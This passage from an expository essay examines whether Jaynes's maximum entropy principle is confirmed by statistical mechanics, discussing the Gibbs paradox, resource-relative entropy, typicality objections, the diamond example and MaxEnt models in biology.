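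¾ × 0.288 + ¼ × 1.386 ≈ 0.562

in units of kT, which is exactly T times the entropy that the particle had before the message. So the information has a physical value, but only to someone who can act on it. If she does nothing, the particle will exchange heat with the bath as it would have done anyway. Those who say that the entropy fell are right about the work she could extract, and those who call this absurd are right about the heat that a calorimeter would record.

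*Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) defends an entropy that depends on information by pointing to the work that the information makes available. In the paradox, a partition separates a mole of one gas from a mole of another at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition raises the entropy by 2Nk log 2, where N is the number of molecules in a mole. If the gases are the same, the entropy doesn't change. Suppose the gases differ in a way that nobody has yet discovered. Chemists who can't tell them apart will calculate that mixing leaves the entropy unchanged, and none of their experiments will contradict this. Later chemists who have a membrane that lets only one of the gases through can extract about 3,500 joules from the mixing at 300 kelvin, and they will say that the entropy rises.

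Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, conclude that such arguments make thermodynamics relative to resources rather than to human beings. This seems the best way to describe the gases, because both groups of chemists are right about the processes they can carry out, and what a membrane can do is an objective matter. A chemist who owns the membrane but forgets what it is for doesn't change the entropy. Jaynes's formula is compatible with this view, because S depends on the choice of macroscopic quantities and on their values. Once people have agreed on the quantities, S is as objective as the energy and volume.

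### What the success of statistical mechanics supports

The canonical distribution can be derived by maximising entropy or by counting the states of the bath, as in the calculation with the crystal. Boltzmann reasoned in much the same way as that calculation. Blumenthal and colleagues set out both routes and call their justifications "fundamentally different". Jaynes starts with limited information and looks for the least committal distribution, while Boltzmann starts with the conservation of energy and the assumption that all states of the same energy are equally probable. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A physical system keeps moving through its possible states and spends most of its time in the macrostate with by far the most microstates. This is why entropy is greatest at equilibrium, but a statistician who maximises entropy has no comparable process to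 rely on.

Shalizi argues in his online notebook, *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), that the rule works in physics as a shortcut for exact calculations about very large samples, and has nothing to do with a logic of induction. He adds that a physicist has a few measurements of collective quantities and no data on individual molecules, whereas a statistician usually has every data point and reduces them to a few averages only by assuming that nothing else matters.

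*Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) makes two objections to deriving equilibrium distributions from maximum entropy. First, the derivation gives the probabilities that an observer should hold, whereas physics needs to explain what occurs in nature. Second, it is unclear why even an observer with limited information should constrain an expected value. Someone who knows the energy of an isolated body to within a small margin should exclude all other energies, rather than fix the average and leave every energy possible. For large bodies the two methods give nearly the same predictions, so the canonical distribution is an acceptable and convenient substitute. The paper instead shows, without using subjective probabilities, that a small part of a large quantum system will typically be in the equilibrium state.

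These objections weaken the claim that the success of statistical mechanics confirms Jaynes's rule, since the same predictions follow without it. They don't show that physics can do without a similar assumption, because the laws of motion alone don't imply that all microstates of an isolated body are equally probable. Calling a property "typical", meaning true of most states, also requires a choice of how to weight the states. Jaynes could say that his principle supplies the equal weights and that the bath calculation then follows. That would defend the principle of indifference in a case where Liouville's theorem and quantum mechanics determine which things to treat alike. It would give little support to the rule for constrained averages, which the calculation doesn't use.

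The maximum entropy rule can depend on a constraint that it can't identify, as diamond shows. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, the equilibrium form of carbon is graphite, so someone who applied the rule knowing only the amount of carbon, its temperature and its pressure would predict that a diamond should be graphite. Physicists get the right answer by adding the constraint that the atoms keep the arrangement of a diamond. They know to add it because diamond turns into graphite far too slowly to observe, which is a fact about dynamics. With this constraint, the rule predicts diamond's heat capacity very well.

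Evidence from outside equilibrium physics would therefore count for more. Blumenthal and colleagues report that maximum entropy models have been useful for predicting protein structure and for describing swarming bacteria, flocks of birds and signals between neurons. A heat bath does not explain these successes. But Blumenthal and colleagues add that the models work only when the constrained averages capture what matters in the system, and that the models' thermodynamic meaning is still disputed. As with Wolf's dice, a good fit may also come more from well-chosen averages than from maximizing entropy.
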